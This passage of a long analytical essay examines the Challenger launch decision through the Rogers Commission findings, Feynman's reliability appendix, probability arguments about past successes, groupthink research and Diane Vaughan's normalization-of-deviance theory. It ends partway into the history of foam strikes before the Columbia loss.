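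Little of the evidence changed during the evening. Thiokol's final fax recommended launching but still described the temperature data as "not conclusive on predicting primary O-ring blowby". Inconclusive data would have kept Challenger on the ground if someone had been required to show that launching was safe, but allowed it to fly under a rule that the launch goes ahead unless someone shows it to be unsafe.

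Nobody could have fully met the second standard. Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints held on launch day. A "proof" that cold would make every joint fail would therefore have been wrong.

Marshall's managers denied pressing Thiokol to change its recommendation. Hardy said the discussion was like many others before flights, and Mason said the remarks about being appalled and waiting until April made little difference to him. Both may have been sincere. Marshall was used to challenging its contractors' data, a habit that makes flying safer when a contractor argues for a launch but made it less safe here, because Thiokol was arguing against one.

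People who rely on a working assumption normally have to defend it, but by January 1986 the people who doubted the joint had to prove it was unsafe. They had a few hours to do so.

### The flights left off the plot

Thiokol's engineers could not prove that the joint would fail, but the flight records supported a stronger argument than the one they made. According to the Commission, managers that night compared temperatures only for the seven flights on which heat had damaged the seals. Those flights showed no visible temperature trend. Four had seals at 63°F or below, three had seals at 66°F or above, and the two with the most damaged joints were the coldest and the warmest.

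The analysis had to include the flights without damage, because they show how often the rings survived at each temperature. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. That figure overstates the pattern a little, since the Commission chose its dividing line after seeing the data, but the pattern is still strong.

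In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) used the records to estimate the risk of the launch itself. Cherry reprints the paper's introduction for statistics students in *Challenger*. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of a yes-or-no event changes with another quantity. For a launch at 31°F, they put the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 13% or more. Waiting until 60°F would have reduced their estimate to about 2%.

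The 13% is an extrapolation to 22 degrees below the coldest previous flight, so the exact figure is unreliable. Even the 2% means losing a vehicle about once in fifty launches. Waiting for warmer weather would have avoided much of the danger on January 28, but the joint would still have been unsafe.

People disagree about whether anyone could have drawn the full plot that night. Edward Tufte, who writes about the visual display of data, blamed the engineers for not making one. The Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation* replies that they didn't have the numbers. Seal temperature differs from air temperature at launch and has to be calculated, and the engineers' charts gave figures for only two flights, 51-C and 61-A. Boisjoly had been trying to get more data since the autumn. The lecture adds that Tufte plotted mainly erosion, while the engineers were more afraid that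 a cold ring would not seal at all.

This is a good defence of the engineers on the night, but not of NASA and Thiokol over the previous year. They had twelve months after 51-C to calculate the other seal temperatures, and the Commission found that neither had analysed the flight history in this way.

### The Commission's explanation

The Commission named the failed joint as the cause of the accident and a "flawed" decision process as a contributing cause. It concluded that the launch would probably not have gone ahead if the officials in charge had known all the facts. Rogers asked four of them, including Aldrich and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters, whether they had known of Thiokol's objections, and all four said no. The launch director, Gene Thomas, said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known.

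The Commission criticized Marshall for trying to solve serious problems internally instead of reporting them upwards, and NASA for letting managers waive launch constraints without every level of management considering them. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer".

Aldrich's testimony shows how many channels had failed. Nobody told him about the call. The August 1985 briefing had gone from Marshall to headquarters without passing through his office, and so had the budget for the new steel segments, which would have alerted him to a problem. He should still have learned of the erosion through the anomaly reporting system, but Marshall no longer classified erosion as an anomaly, so it filed no reports of it.

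Poor communication explains why Aldrich and Moore didn't intervene. It explains less well why Mulloy and Reinartz favoured launching, since they had heard the engineers' case at length. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, is an intermediate case. At about five in the morning he learned that some people at Thiokol had at first advised against launching below 53°F. He also saw Kilminster's signed fax, considered the matter settled, and told nobody above him. Uncertainty absorption had removed most of the doubt from the warning he received, and he testified that he would have objected if he had known how many of the engineers were opposed.

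The Commission looked further back than the launch and found that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risks apparently because they "got away with it last time". The phrase came from Feynman, who developed the idea in his own appendix.

### Feynman's appendix

Richard Feynman began *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986) with the disagreement within NASA over the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew. Estimates ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

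The record of past flights supported the engineers' view. Louis Ullian, a range safety officer, counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs. He thought great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that these rockets carried no crew, and that on a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

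Marshall's engineers estimated a failure rate of 1 in 300 for the Shuttle's liquid-fueled main engines, while their managers gave 1 in 100,000. Feynman didn't claim to know whether the managers believed this figure or only used it in public. The gap is therefore good evidence that an unsupported number had become official, but weaker evidence of what anyone privately thought.

He also found that the standards for approving flights had become less strict over time. His most detailed example is the turbine blades in a main-engine fuel pump. Under the original rule, NASA would approve a part for a given running time only if two samples had run for twice that time without failing. The Federal Aviation Administration, whose practice NASA had apparently followed, counts a cracked blade as a failure. Engineers found the first cracks after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. A safety factor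 of two would have limited the blades to about 690 seconds, but NASA set the limit at 1,375. Later, people at NASA argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

Feynman conceded that the looser rule might be safe, since three engines had run for a long time with cracked blades, but he objected that nobody knew whether cracks always grew slowly enough. Thiokol didn't make the engines and Mulloy didn't manage them, so if standards slipped there in the same way, the personalities on the booster project don't fully explain what happened.

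Feynman objected to the claim that the seals had "a safety factor of three". A bridge with a safety factor of three is built to carry three times the expected load without damage. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the depth of the erosion could not measure a margin of safety.

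The arithmetic also gave a generous safety margin. A ring had survived losing 0.125 inches in a test, which was 3.3 times the erosion on 51-C but only 1.4 times Thiokol's calculated limit of 0.090 inches.

Feynman then examined the mathematical model of erosion and found "nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer". Its makers had assumed that the amount of rubber lost depended on the heat reaching it, raised to the power 0.58. They had no physical theory for that exponent and chose it because it fitted data on a similar material, though some of those measurements were twice the value on the curve and others half. If a limit of 0.090 inches were wrong by the same factor, the real loss could reach 0.180 inches, more than the 0.125 inches in the successful test. How strongly the gas would strike the ring was also unpredictable, because that depended on holes in the putty.

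In a lecture at the California Institute of Technology, Feynman (1987) described the attitude behind these arguments. If the seals leaked a little and the flight succeeded, people concluded that the leak wasn't serious, and they accepted the next leak because it was "no worse than the time before".

### What twenty-four successes were worth

Mulloy had cited 24 successful flights during the call. The odds rule shows that those flights gave little reason to prefer either the engineers' estimate or the managers'.

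If each flight has a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row is 0.99 to the power of 24, or 79%. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it is 99.98%. The 24 successes are therefore only 1.27 times as likely under the managers' figure, and someone who began undecided between the two figures should have moved from 50% to 56% in favour of the managers'. Even a vehicle with a 1 in 25 chance of failure on each flight would get through 24 flights 38% of the time.

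Feynman compared flying with damaged seals to Russian roulette, and a calculation supports the comparison. Someone who doesn't know whether a revolver is empty or has one bullet in its six chambers learns little from surviving one pull of the trigger. Survival is certain if the revolver is empty and has a five-in-six chance if it isn't, a ratio of 1.2. Twenty-four successful Shuttle flights were only slightly better evidence for choosing between the two estimates. Starting from even odds, NASA would have needed about 345 successes in a row to justify 97% confidence in the managers' figure. At the pace of the first 24 flights, that would have taken nearly seventy years.

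The damaged rings found after some flights were also evidence against the joint, but people who called those flights successes counted only the safe landings. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sound joint damages a ring on one flight in twenty and an unsound joint on one in four. A single damaged ring is then 5 to 1 evidence that the joint is unsound, which is far stronger than the evidence 24 safe landings give for the managers' estimate.

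The later record supports the engineers' estimate. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on the programme's 113th mission. The chance of two or more losses in 113 flights is about 31% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and less than one in a million if it is 1 in 100,000.

### Cutting margins after success

In the calculation so far, the risk is fixed, so each success provides at least a little reassurance. Starbuck and Milliken (1988) argued in *Challenger* that people change the risk in response to their successes. As flights succeed, decision-makers come to think the next success is more likely, and they get used to conditions that once alarmed them. Engineers and managers, whose goals partly conflict, keep adjusting the system as they try to learn from experience. Starbuck and Milliken called this "fine-tuning", which lowers the chance of success and continues until something serious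 goes wrong.

A hypothetical programme shows why the people involved might not notice the risk rising. The risk of failure starts at 1 in 1,000 per flight. After every ten successes, the managers decide they have been too cautious and cut a test or an inspection, which doubles the risk. By the fifth group of ten flights, the risk is 16 in 1,000 per flight, yet the chance that all fifty flights succeed is still 73%. Most such programmes would therefore have a perfect record after fifty flights, and everyone would feel more confident than at the start, even though the risk was 16 times higher.

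Starbuck and Milliken's account fits the turbine blades well but the field joint less well, because NASA and Thiokol also took precautions at the joint, such as the stronger leak check, and some of these made the damage worse. The main change at the joint was in how much damage people would tolerate.

Fine-tuning is also hard to condemn in general. First designs often include unnecessary precautions, and a team that never removed any would waste money and time that it could spend on real dangers. Removing a precaution is reasonable when someone has tested for the danger it was meant to prevent. Twenty uneventful flights are a poor substitute for that test, especially if the danger arises only once in five hundred flights.

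### Groupthink

Other researchers focused on the meeting. In the early 1970s the psychologist Irving Janis had proposed that close-knit groups can want agreement so much that they stop assessing their options realistically. He called this groupthink, and developed the idea from American foreign-policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba.

*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out Janis's model of groupthink as a causal chain. The first condition is cohesion, and Janis thought groupthink would not occur without it. Faults in the organization make groupthink more likely: the group is cut off from outsiders, its leader pushes a preferred answer, it has no methodical way of making decisions, and its members have similar backgrounds and views. Stress also makes it more likely, particularly when members see little hope of a better answer than the leader's, or when recent failures,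 a very hard task or a moral dilemma have shaken their confidence.

Under these conditions members seek agreement, and eight symptoms appear. The table gives the nearest match for each in the testimony about January 27.

| Symptom | Nearest match on January 27 |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Mulloy's appeal to 24 successful flights |
| Belief in the group's own morality | None obvious |
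| Explaining away warnings | The threefold margin for erosion |
| Stereotyped views of opponents | None obvious |
| Pressure on dissenters | Hardy's "appalled"; Mason's request to Lund |
| Self-censorship | The engineers' silence after the caucus |
| Illusion of unanimity | No answer when Reinartz asked for objections |
| "Mindguards" who shield the group from bad news | Reinartz's decision not to tell Aldrich |

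The symptoms lead to seven defects in the decision. The group considers too few options and too few of its objectives, and it doesn't re-examine the choice it prefers or the ones it has rejected. It looks for too little information, favours information that supports its choice, and makes no plan for failure.

Some of the matches in the table are loose. A mindguard keeps bad news from the group, but Reinartz kept it from someone outside the group. Janis's groups are close-knit and avoid open disagreement, whereas the people on the call worked for a customer and its contractor in three states and argued openly for about two hours.

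Esser and Lindoerfer (1989), in *Groupthink and the space shuttle challenger accident*, tried to replace this kind of matching with a count. They coded each statement in the Commission's report that bore on any part of Janis's model as evidence for or against groupthink. About two-thirds of the 88 statements supported it. The proportion rose during the last 24 hours before launch and then stayed high.

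Moorhead, Ference and Neck (1991) also relied on the Commission's report and concluded that all eight symptoms of groupthink were present. They proposed a revision of the model in which time pressure and the leader's style affect how readily the conditions produce the symptoms. The group most at risk would have little time and a leader who has made his preference known, which describes the caucus in Utah fairly well.

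### How well groupthink survived testing

Aldag and Fuller found serious problems with the count. The 88 statements came from an investigation of a failure. Esser and Lindoerfer had no successful decision to compare them with, and acknowledged that any theory of bad decision-making might have fitted them equally well. None of the statements concerned cohesion, which was supposed to be essential. The rise towards the end may show only that people were reaching a decision, since any group's members agree more as they settle on an answer.

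Independent analyses of the disaster also disagreed. Moorhead and his colleagues found eight symptoms, but Esser (1998) reports in *Alive and Well after 25 Years* that his own later analysis found five, leaving out invulnerability, morality and stereotyping. Both analyses relied mainly on the Commission's report, so the difference must lie largely in how the researchers read it.

Aldag and Fuller objected more broadly to how researchers chose cases. Most picked a notorious failure and then searched it for symptoms. They were likely to find some, because people who know that a decision turned out badly tend to infer that the process was bad too. Studying only failures cannot show what causes them, because it leaves out how often the same symptoms precede a success. The readiness reviews before the 24 successful flights would have been an obvious comparison. If those reviews also involved pressure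 on doubters and untested agreement, the symptoms would do little to explain why the 25th flight was lost.

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of hindsight, and Esser reviewed eleven of them. Researchers typically gave groups of students a problem to solve and varied how well the members knew or expected to like one another, or how the leader behaved. The results gave little support to the idea that cohesion harms decisions. Leana (1985) found that members of less cohesive groups held back more of what they knew, the reverse of Janis's prediction. An analysis combining nine studies found no overall link between cohesion and the quality of decisions.

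The evidence on leadership was stronger. Groups whose leaders pushed their own answer generally mentioned fewer facts or considered fewer solutions. Aldag and Fuller gave this finding little weight, because a group whose leader discourages alternatives will consider fewer of them almost by definition. They also noted that no study had tested the whole groupthink model, and that none had produced results entirely consistent with it.

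Even a well-supported theory of groupthink would explain only part of the Challenger case. Engineers had first measured the joint opening in September 1977, more than eight years before the call, and many people had joined and left the project since then. The managers in the caucus took the erosion margin and the claim of a dependable backup from existing files. Without the call, NASA would have launched, because the seals were not on anyone's agenda. Years of earlier reviews had made the decision to launch easy, and the meeting failed to stop it.

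Defenders of the groupthink theory had answers to several of these objections. Esser argued that most of the experiments had not created real cohesion, since telling strangers that they will probably get along doesn't make them a cohesive group. He also thought that researchers should look for the overall pattern rather than require every symptom. That looser standard makes the theory harder to refute, and Janis himself had rejected it in 1989, insisting that practically all the symptoms had to be present.

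Tetlock and colleagues (1992) gave a stronger reply. They compared historians' accounts of ten government decisions with profiles of an ideal groupthink group and an ideal careful one, and their results matched Janis's division of his seven original cases. They did not classify the failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980 as groupthink, so their method did more than relabel failures. But an earlier, more casual study had found all eight symptoms of groupthink in the same rescue attempt. Tetlock and colleagues also found that faults in a group's structure and procedures mattered, but found little sign that cohesion or stress did. This leaves a theory simpler than Janis's and closer to the Commission's.

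McCauley (1989), whose work Esser also reviews, asked whether members of such groups change their minds. He distinguished internalization, in which members come to believe the group's view, from compliance, in which they go along with it in public but disagree in private. Two of six decisions he classed as groupthink involved compliance. The distinction resembles the one between belief and acceptance, and Boisjoly's conduct fits compliance. He said nothing when Reinartz asked for objections, but he left the room, in his words, "feeling badly defeated". Lucas testified that by about five the next morning, Reinartz was describing Thiokol and Marshall as unanimous.

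## Diane Vaughan's theory of the normalization of deviance, 1996

Groupthink theory deals with what happens inside a meeting, but NASA and Thiokol had been approving damaged seals for years before the call on January 27. The sociologist Diane Vaughan set out to explain those years in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the disaster. The book argues that the people responsible made a terrible mistake but did not commit misconduct. Vaughan called the process behind the mistake the normalization of deviance, in which a group redefines one anomaly after another as acceptable.

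Vaughan had expected to find that managers knowingly took the risk. She recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the Presidential Commission's report made it look as though "amoral, calculating managers" had launched Challenger despite the danger.

### The misconduct hypothesis

Vaughan already had a theory that organizations break rules because competition for scarce money pushes them to, their complexity gives them opportunities, and regulators fail to deter them. She had been comparing corporate crime, police misconduct and domestic violence, and she wanted to add an organization not run for profit. NASA seemed ideal because it was short of money and had promised Congress frequent flights, and the Commission had accused its managers of breaking rules.

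Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes how the hypothesis failed. She had decided that misconduct required a broken rule, so she picked the three most controversial violations the Commission had alleged and looked up the rules. In the thirteenth month, she concluded that the managers had followed them. She dropped the hypothesis and began to reconstruct every decision about the boosters from 1977 on. She had planned a single chapter, but the work took nearly ten years.

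Vaughan had access to more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents at the National Archives, along with transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60% of the interviewees had never testified to the Commission. She also watched videotapes of the hearings, obtained the engineering risk assessments for every launch, and interviewed participants herself. She waited until 1992 to interview the five most important NASA managers, by which time she knew enough to ask questions that the Commission had not asked.

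Mulloy waived a launch constraint before each flight in late 1985. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception to a rule after an extra review. On the videotapes, though, Commission members ask angrily why anyone would "waive" a constraint, as if the word meant "ignore". Feynman was also astonished to find "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, the only charts the Commission had pulled. Vaughan found the same phrase on charts for other parts of the Shuttle and traced it to a NASA document, written before the first flight, that told engineers to decide whether the risks left after all their precautions were acceptable.

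Vaughan's conclusion that nobody broke any rules is stronger than the evidence allows. Mulloy's waivers are hard to reconcile with Marshall's own definition of a constraint, and Marshall broke NASA's procedures by not reporting the constraint to Houston. Still, a manager can break a reporting rule and honestly believe the joint is safe, so her larger argument doesn't depend on everyone having followed the rules.

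### Whether they believed it

Vaughan's best evidence of sincerity is that engineers and managers reached the earlier decisions together. The engineers who opposed launching Challenger had prepared the charts that justified previous flights. The booster engineers had once forced a two-month launch delay, and NASA had postponed the flight before Challenger seven times. People willing to launch at any risk would hardly have delayed launches like this. Vaughan reports in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) that even after the call on January 27, all but one of Thiokol's engineers expected further damage to the seals but not a catastrophe.

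Some of this evidence shows acceptance more clearly than belief, since an engineer who signs a chart may still have doubts. Vaughan reports that before the call both Ray and Boisjoly agreed that the boosters were an acceptable risk, yet Boisjoly had objected to that position in his July 1985 memo. Another engineer told investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop the flights, but that he was "not of that grade structure". The evidence for sincere belief is therefore stronger for the managers than for some of the engineers under them.

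### The five steps

Vaughan found the same five-step sequence in the booster records from launch to launch. The decision to keep flying after flight 51-I in August 1985 shows how the sequence worked.

1. *Signal of danger.* Engineers found that hot gas had removed 0.064 inches of rubber from a ring in a nozzle joint.
2. *Official acknowledgement.* Because of the launch constraint, Mulloy had to bring the problem to the next readiness review.
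3. *Review of the evidence.* Engineers and managers compared the damage with what they had seen before.
4. *Official acceptance of the risk.* The headquarters review heard that the erosion was "within experience base", and Mulloy waived the constraint.
5. *Launch.* The next Shuttle flew and came back safely.

The drift happened in the third step. The original design allowed no erosion, so 0.064 inches was a failure by that standard. But by August the "experience base" included flight 51-B, which had 0.171 inches of erosion in April, and 0.064 inches looked mild in comparison. Once NASA had accepted some damage and flown safely, it used that damage as the precedent for judging the next case.

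Small steps of this kind can add up quickly. Suppose a team will accept any anomaly that is no more than 20% worse than the last one it accepted. After ten such decisions, it could be accepting anomalies six times as bad as the first. If the team had compared each anomaly with the first one instead, it would have rejected the second 20% increase.

Damage to the seals did not increase so steadily. The deepest erosion in a field joint, the type of joint whose failure destroyed Challenger, still dated from the second flight. Vaughan's description of a group that accepted "more and more erosion" fits the nozzle joints better. In the field joints, damage became more frequent and changed in kind, as gas began to get past the primary ring and heat reached the secondary.

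At each of the five steps, the engineers had an analysis of the latest damage, usually a remedy, and then a safe flight that seemed to confirm both. Nobody had to lie or be reckless. A manager who read only the most recent file would have found a reasonable case for flying.

### A belief that the work group made

Vaughan gave three linked causes for the repetition and thought none was sufficient alone. One, which she called the production of culture, was that the people who worked on the boosters every day built up a shared belief about them and passed it on. To launch, they had to certify each part as an acceptable risk, which required them to turn uncertain findings into definite ones. The certificate then became the starting point for whoever looked at the problem next.

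The pattern of damage also seldom alarmed the engineers. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by several without any, which suggested that the latest remedy had worked. Others were weak, because the engineers could blame something unlikely to happen again, such as the record cold before flight 51-C. When damage became common, they treated it as routine. Little short of an actual failure could therefore have worried the group.

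Vaughan thought a sudden jump in damage or a visible pattern might still have overturned the belief. But the work group never plotted the damage against temperature. Two Commission investigators who were not engineers did so after the accident.

This account also shows how an assumption can harden as people join and leave a project. In *System Effects* (2005), Vaughan describes newcomers who accept an inherited decision without questioning it, or who object at first but give way once they learn the reasoning and are told that this is how things are done.

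### The culture of production

The work group's belief might not have lasted if it had conflicted with the expectations around it. Vaughan used "culture of production" to mean the wider expectations in NASA and the engineering profession that made continuing to fly seem like ordinary good work. NASA had kept the quantitative rigour of the Apollo moon programme, but it had sold the Shuttle to Congress as a vehicle that would largely pay for itself, which made cost and schedule part of everyone's job. The growing use of contractors had also brought many procedures.

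In Vaughan's account, production pressure affects which problems get attention. Bosses seldom order people to ignore a danger. One booster manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on parachutes than on seals, because a booster whose parachutes failed sank, which was expensive. "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings," he said.

Completing every required review also made people feel that they had done everything possible for safety. The respect for numbers worked against Boisjoly on the night before the launch, because he could not quantify his concern. Vaughan argued that NASA was right to demand rigorous figures from anyone who wanted to launch, but that in unprecedented cold it should have accepted the qualitative judgement of the people who knew the joint best as a reason to wait.

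The culture of production explains why nobody reopens an assumption. Testing the joint properly would have meant stopping flights, and the group needed a strong reason to ask for that. They had no such reason while everyone treated the joint as an acceptable risk, and they were unlikely to find one without the tests.

### Structural secrecy

NASA had several safety bodies and a four-level readiness review in which people from outside the work group challenged its analysis, but none of them stopped the flights. The Commission blamed managers for withholding information. Vaughan replied that the seal damage was common knowledge at NASA, but people outside the work group did not realize how serious it was. She attributed this to structural secrecy, her term for the way division of labour and hierarchy keep information from people who need it without anyone hiding it.

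At the lowest level of review, engineers could argue all day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the booster presentation had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes. This shrinkage is an example of what March and Simon called uncertainty absorption, and Vaughan also explained why the checks failed. Reviewers could look for flaws in the work group's analysis, but they relied on that same group for all their data. Outside safety panels seldom heard about a problem unless NASA's engineers had already classed it as serious. Four levels of approval therefore added much less assurance than four independent tests would have.

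Vaughan found the same thing in the call that night, which linked 34 people in three places. While Thiokol's line was muted, people in Alabama and Florida expected the company to stop the launch. Thiokol's engineers didn't know that. When the company came back and recommended launching, listeners elsewhere didn't know that its engineers still objected. NASA and Thiokol never brought all the participants together afterwards to compare what they had heard. Some were shocked to learn from Vaughan's draft chapter what had happened at the other locations.

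### Choice, power and responsibility

Nearly everyone who had taken part in the call accepted Vaughan's reconstruction when she sent it to them. Boisjoly was the exception and told her, "You make us sound like puppets."

Allinson (1998) made a similar complaint in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of the book. He argued that "mistake" describes something like pressing the wrong button, while Vaughan's own evidence is full of choices. NASA picked Thiokol's booster although it ranked last on design, and flew without a way for the crew to escape. Vaughan herself had written that top officials "purposefully weakened" the internal safety system. Nobody told the astronauts about the seals. Allinson also thought that if managers were following the rules when they kept the engineers' objections from their superiors, they should have broken the rules.

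Some of these points are irrelevant. The choice of contractor in 1973 shows poor priorities, but it can't show that anyone in 1986 knew the joint would fail. Allinson also relied on the claim that the engineers unanimously opposed the launch, which Vaughan disputed. By her count, 15 working engineers took part in the call, and the Commission heard only from the seven who opposed launching, not from those who favoured it.

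Allinson's criticism of the book's claim of inevitability is stronger. The book says it is "unlikely that the decision they reached could have been otherwise", and classes Challenger as a "normal accident", Charles Perrow's term for a failure that complex systems make inevitable. Allinson notes that Perrow himself did not think Challenger was one. The testimony supports Perrow, because several senior officials said they would have stopped the launch if they had known of the engineers' objections. One more telephone call might have been enough to stop it, so it matters who could have made that call and chose not to.

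McDonald, who was in Florida and had argued against the launch, later described the pressure on Thiokol's executives in *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (McDonald and Hansen, 2009). NASA had put off signing a large contract and was considering a second supplier, which together could have cost the company more than a billion dollars. Understanding Society's *O-rings and production pressure* (2019) compares his book with Vaughan's and concludes that executives at both NASA and Thiokol put business ahead of safety. It rejects the defence that this is clear only in hindsight, because the engineers had given specific, evidence-based reasons for concern well before the launch.

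Vaughan had anticipated part of this argument. She wrote in 1996 that NASA's harshest critics, including McDonald and Boisjoly, had not accused anyone of knowingly breaking safety rules to keep to the schedule. A billion-dollar contract is certainly a motive to launch, but it is also a motive to find the case for launching convincing, and the two are hard to tell apart in the records.

Sincere belief may explain the years of reviews better than it explains the night before the launch. Engineers and managers kept agreeing on the record throughout the reviews. But in the private half-hour at Thiokol, the four managers had just heard their own specialists advise against launching, and they approved the flight on data that they themselves called inconclusive. That decision is the closest thing in the case to a knowing gamble, although the managers took their reasons from files accepted over the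 years.

Vaughan's later writing says more about power and blame than her critics suggest. In her 1998 article she said that Congress, the White House and NASA's leaders had "set up the tragedy" through political bargains, although she didn't think they intended harm either. She considered punishment appropriate but insufficient, because whoever takes over the job will face the same pressures. In 2005 she wrote that NASA could have prevented the accident, which is hard to reconcile with the book's language about inevitability.

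### Hindsight and the missing successes

The word "deviance" is also open to objection because people at NASA did not think they were deviating from anything, and outsiders applied the label after seven people had died. Vaughan accused the Commission of the same error of hindsight. It had three months, searched its database by keyword, relied on investigators' briefings, and read old memos knowing that the explosion had happened.

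Vaughan's theory can be partly defended against the charge of hindsight. The booster's designers had predicted no erosion, so anyone could have recognized the first eroded ring as a deviation in 1981. Calling the later decisions an "incremental descent into poor judgment" is harder to defend, because the five steps also describe sensible learning. A team goes through all five when it finds an unexpected scratch, tests it, shows that it is harmless and flies again. The two cases differ in whether the evidence in the third step would have looked different if the part had been dangerous, and much of the evidence on the seals would have looked the same.

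Vaughan has written that the gradual acceptance of anomalies "is part of all change". If so, it must usually end harmlessly, and one disaster is not enough to determine how often it doesn't. NASA gave more than 700 Shuttle parts the same criticality rating as the booster joint, and accepted anomalies on many parts of the vehicle, but nobody seems to have counted the critical parts in which it normalized anomalies. If one such part destroyed a Shuttle, the process ended in disaster 2% of the time if there were, hypothetically, fifty of them, and 50% of the time if there were only two.

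Vaughan made a prediction at the end of her book, warning that budget cuts and production goals were again shaping NASA. In 2003 NASA lost Columbia, but the loss alone is weak support for her theory. If each flight had a 1 in 100 risk of losing the Shuttle, the chance of at least one loss in the 88 missions after Challenger was about 59%, whatever NASA's culture was like. A close match between the decisions that preceded the two accidents would be better support. Columbia's investigators reported such a match, but Vaughan wrote a chapter of their report, as she says in *NASA Revisited*, so their finding is not an independent check.

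Vaughan has also looked for comparisons outside NASA. Her earlier research on couples who separate had found the same mixed, weak and routine signals, which kept the partner being left from noticing until too late. Vaughan (2024) describes *Dead Reckoning*, her 2021 book on air traffic control, as her "negative case", a study of a system that mostly gets things right. The Challenger research lacked this kind of comparison, but a rate can't be calculated from one successful system. In 2005 she acknowledged that researchers knew less about organizations that begin to normalize deviance and then stop.

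### What normalization predicts that groupthink does not

Groupthink should occur in a close-knit group that suppresses doubts, and its effects should be visible in a particular decision. If Vaughan is right, the standard should instead drift over many meetings, even when members change and reviewers argue fiercely. The files should also contain dissent, because people can hear an objection, answer it with an analysis, record both and carry on.

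Ray's and Miller's memos, Boisjoly's warning and the August 1985 briefing on the booster joint all survive, and most of them reached people with some authority over the joint. Vaughan explains why such warnings had so little force. For example, "catastrophe" was an official category for the effect of a part's failure, so when Boisjoly used the word, managers could read it as a routine classification. This is plausible for that one word, but Boisjoly also wrote that it would be a "jump ball" whether the backup ring held, and that phrase was not a NASA category.

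Inviting more disagreement is a remedy for groupthink, but it may achieve little against normalization, because the team will process each objection in the usual way. The team would do better to compare every new anomaly with the original standard. A lack of written objections doesn't show that a team is free of normalization. As Vaughan pointed out in *System Effects*, worried memos had accumulated for years before Challenger, but there were none in the history of foam strikes before the loss of Columbia.

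## The foam strikes on Columbia and the theory of sensemaking, 2003–2009

Engineers left few written objections to foam strikes, although the rule against them was as strict as any rule on the booster seals. Under the specification for the Shuttle's external fuel tank, "no debris shall emanate from the critical zone". On January 16, 2003, a block of insulating foam broke off the tank during launch and hit Columbia's left wing. Columbia broke up on its way home on February 1, killing all seven people aboard.

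The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the history of foam loss over 113 missions and reprints many of the e-mails and meeting transcripts from the last of them. Few other records show in such detail how people responded to strong evidence against something they had believed for years.

### A rule that no flight met

The tank held liquid oxygen at −297°F and liquid hydrogen at −423°F. Without insulation, ice would have built up on the outside, broken off at launch and hit the orbiter, the winged vehicle that carried the crew. Machines therefore sprayed most of the tank with an inch or two of foam, and workers shaped thicker pieces by hand over some fittings. Two of these pieces, the bipod ramps, covered the forward attachment between the tank and the orbiter.

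The orbiter's heat shield was so fragile that lightly pressing a thumbnail into parts of it left a mark. Tiles covered the orbiter's underside, and panels of a composite called reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC) covered the front edges of its wings. The designers had assumed that only tiny debris would hit the shield, so they required it to withstand an impact of just 0.006 foot-pounds. A second rule prohibited the Shuttle from shedding debris that would endanger the crew or vehicle, or "adversely impact turnaround operations", the work of preparing an orbiter for its next flight.

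No mission met these requirements. After the first flight, in 1981, NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles, and engineers said that if they had expected so much debris they would have struggled to clear Columbia for launch. Over the life of the programme, orbiters came back with an average of 143 dents in their tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across. NASA had pictures of 79 missions, and foam loss was visible on 65 of them.

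Managers took foam strikes seriously at first. When Aldrich, who ran the Shuttle programme, testified about Challenger in 1986, he cited the handling of foam as an example of good practice. He said a contractor had been "very conservative" about damaged tiles because damage to the heat shield was damage to the orbiter.

### Seven losses from the left ramp

Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp. The Board found that this ramp had lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10%. It found no losses from the right ramp in 66 flights, and NASA could not explain the difference.

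| Flight | Foam missing from the left ramp | How NASA treated it |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Anomaly, closed after tile repairs |
| STS-32R, January 1990 | Edge of a hole up to 28 inches wide | Anomaly, closed with a theory about trapped gas |
| STS-50, June 1992 | About 26 by 10 inches | Anomaly, closed under two labels |
| STS-52, October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | Not noticed until 2003 |
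| STS-62, March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | Not noticed until 2003 |
| STS-112, October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | An "action", not an anomaly |
| STS-107, January 2003 | About 20 by 10 by 6 inches | Anomaly, after the loss of Columbia |

When managers formally classified a problem as an "in-flight anomaly," a named part of NASA had to fix it before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. After STS-7, the orbiter project closed the anomaly because it had repaired the damaged tiles, although the repairs did nothing to prevent another foam strike. The paperwork for the next flight did not mention fixing the foam.

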